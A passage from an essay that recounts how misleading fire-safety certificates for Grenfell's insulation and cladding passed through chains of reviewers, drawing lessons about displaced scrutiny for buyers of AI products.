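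Kingspan then changed how it made K15. In 2007 and 2008, four test walls containing the new version failed, and a Kingspan employee, Ivor Meredith, described one of the tests as a "raging inferno". Kingspan did not tell the BBA that these walls had failed or that the 2005 test had used the old version. Its staff also supplied some of the wording for the BBA's 2008 certificate, including the false claim that "the product meets the criteria" for the full-scale test.

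Kingspan next applied to LABC, which gave the assessment to David Jones, a council inspector in Herefordshire. The county had no buildings over 18 metres, and Jones had no training in fire testing. LABC told him he could accept the BBA certificate at face value, and he expected LABC to check his work. He copied the list of tests from the BBA certificate without reading the test reports. In 2009 he certified that K15 "can be considered a material of limited combustibility", a stronger claim than the BBA had made.

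Inside Housing's *Building control inspector who produced crucial certificate claims he was misled* reports that Jones admitted taking inaccurate information at "face value". The inquiry found that Kingspan had deliberately misled him and that LABC had let him down. Kingspan's two representatives denied telling him that K15 was of limited combustibility. But Jones, who had not checked the relevant tables in the government guidance, agreed that he would not have used the phrase if he had.

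LABC's reviewers missed it too. They asked only why the certificate was for a system when K15 was a product. Later that year a director of Rockwool, a competitor that stood to gain, correctly complained that K15 was not of limited combustibility. LABC's technical head, Barry Turner, took months to reply and then refused to discuss the matter with a competitor.

Several reviews are much less useful when each relies on the one before. Suppose three reviewers each have a 60% chance of noticing a false claim. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 94%. If the second and third accept the first reviewer's conclusion, the chance stays at 60%. It may fall further if the first reviewer takes less care because someone else will check.

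### Customers stopped asking questions

The LABC certificate noticeably reduced customers' questions to Kingspan about using K15 on tall buildings. Meredith had been "drowning in inquiries" before it, but in August 2009, three months after LABC issued it, he told colleagues that these questions had stopped. His manager, Philip Heath, had meanwhile stopped full-scale testing and decided to rely on the certificate "until we are challenged".

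This is stronger evidence of displaced scrutiny than any of the AI cases, because the same seller received far fewer questions after the certificate than before it. The evidence comes from one internal email, though, and some customers may have taken their questions elsewhere. Customers who believed an experienced inspector had assessed K15 also had a sensible reason to stop asking. The certificate was wrong, but they could not easily have known how little work had gone into it.

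In a submission to the inquiry, Kingspan (2020) argued that the rules had allowed K15 on tall buildings as part of a cladding system that could be shown to comply. This was true, but it doesn't justify the certificates, which made claims about K15 itself.

### The architect, the contractor and the council

In February 2014, Wehrle told Arconic's sales staff that all Reynobond 55 PE panels were now rated E and that staff could no longer use the B rating. Eleven weeks later, Deborah French, who sold the panels in Britain, sent the unchanged BBA certificate to Harley, Grenfell's cladding contractor, without mentioning the new rating. Harley forwarded the certificate to Rydon, the main contractor, and Studio E, the architect.

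Celotex sent Harley an LABC certificate for RS5000 that August. The inspector who prepared it had copied its key claim, including a typing error, from a Celotex email. Celotex had also put fire-resistant boards in its test wall and did not mention them in its marketing.

The companies working on Grenfell were therefore deceived about both products, but they still had to establish how the finished wall met the regulations. According to the refurbishment volume of the *Phase 2 Report* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024), most witnesses involved in the design thought it followed the guidance on individual materials or did not know which option it followed. Those who thought it followed the guidance should have noticed a problem, because the guidance required insulation of limited combustibility, whereas Celotex was promoting RS5000 based on a full-scale test, which belonged to the other option.

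Harley knew how to ask for better evidence. In January 2015, a customer on a different project asked exactly how RS5000 had been fixed and covered in the test, and what the results were. Daniel Anketell-Jones of Harley passed the questions to Celotex.

The inquiry held all three reviewers responsible despite the manufacturers' dishonesty. It found that Studio E should have recognised that the panels were dangerous, as a reasonably competent architect would have. Harley paid too little attention to fire safety because it thought others, and ultimately the council's building control department, would make sure the design was safe. The department failed to ensure that the design met the regulations. The inquiry also found that everyone involved in choosing the materials thought someone else was responsible for their safety.

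The manufacturers and certifiers also placed responsibility on one another. Arconic argued that designers had to decide whether a panel suited their building, while the BBA expected Arconic to volunteer its test results. LABC relied on the BBA. Each position had some basis, since designers must check their designs and manufacturers must disclose their tests. But each party treated another's duty as evidence that the work had been done.

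### An inspector that knew the certificate was wrong

The National House Building Council (NHBC), the country's largest private building control body, did not inspect Grenfell, but it approved many other tall buildings containing K15. Its senior staff knew by 2013 that K15 was combustible and did not meet the guidance on individual materials. NHBC kept approving K15 despite describing the product's certificate as "garbage", according to the trade magazine Building.

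Diane Marshall of NHBC told the inquiry that the guidance allowed inspectors to accept certificates from approved schemes as evidence. The inquiry agreed that they could normally do this, but not when a certificate was ambiguous or obviously wrong. This limit is reasonable because it doesn't require inspectors to repeat every test.

John Lewis, NHBC's fire engineer, gave a more practical explanation. He thought rejecting K15 would cause an uproar in the industry and would achieve little because council inspectors would accept the LABC certificate. NHBC's behaviour fits the cover account because its staff kept relying on a certificate they did not believe.

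When Lewis asked Kingspan for evidence in late 2013, the company referred him to the BBA certificate. But the certificate referred readers back to Kingspan for advice about tall buildings, so neither offered an independent answer.

Wintech, a façade consultancy, had been questioning Kingspan's claims since 2006. It saw that one test on a masonry wall could not support the use of K15 insulation on steel-framed buildings. NHBC met Wintech in November 2013 but did not require better evidence until February 2015, and even then exempted projects that had begun before 2014. Kingspan threatened legal action in response to the new policy.

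In slides for a 2015 meeting, a Celotex employee sorted potential customers into three tiers. The inquiry concluded that Celotex saw customers who knew less about the rules as easier to sell to, although the employee denied that the slides meant this. If the inquiry is right, sellers may direct misleading marks at the buyers least able to check them.

### Changes to product certification

The government has since made some of these certificates less important. In 2018 it banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres in England, so a favourable certificate can no longer get a combustible product approved for those walls. In March 2025 it removed Class 0 from its fire-safety guidance in favour of the European ratings. Building inspectors in England must now register and show that they are competent.

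The inquiry also recommended that a single construction regulator assess products and issue certificates. Manufacturers would have to give the regulator a product's full testing history, and each certificate would include the test results that support it. These requirements would address Arconic's selective disclosure more directly than clearer wording would, provided the regulator could detect and punish omissions.

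In its February 2025 response, the government supported having a single regulator but did not want it to test or certify products, because that would create a conflict of interest. It proposed closer oversight of the existing certifiers instead. The regulator would then not have to judge its own certificates, but manufacturers would still pay the bodies that assess their products.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

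Building products can change between the test and the sale. Kingspan changed K15 after its successful test, and in 2012 Celotex, without telling the BBA, changed an ingredient in the insulation it later sold as RS5000. Buyers of building products and of AI therefore need to know which version the certifier examined. A panel stays much the same once it is on a building, but an AI vendor can change its model after the customer has signed, so AI buyers need to ask again after each major update.

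AI buyers also have some advantages over architects choosing cladding. A company can often try an AI product on a few hundred of its own tasks, which is easier than building and burning a full-size wall. A vendor may also be able to fix a software fault within days, while replacing a tower's cladding is a major construction project.

The Grenfell case can't show how often certificates mislead people, because the inquiry examined these products only after a disaster. The inquiry's witnesses had reasons to blame one another. The Attorney General had promised not to use their evidence against them in a British prosecution, which may have made them more candid, but their reputations were still at stake. The emails are more reliable evidence of what people knew, since most senders did not expect outsiders to read them.
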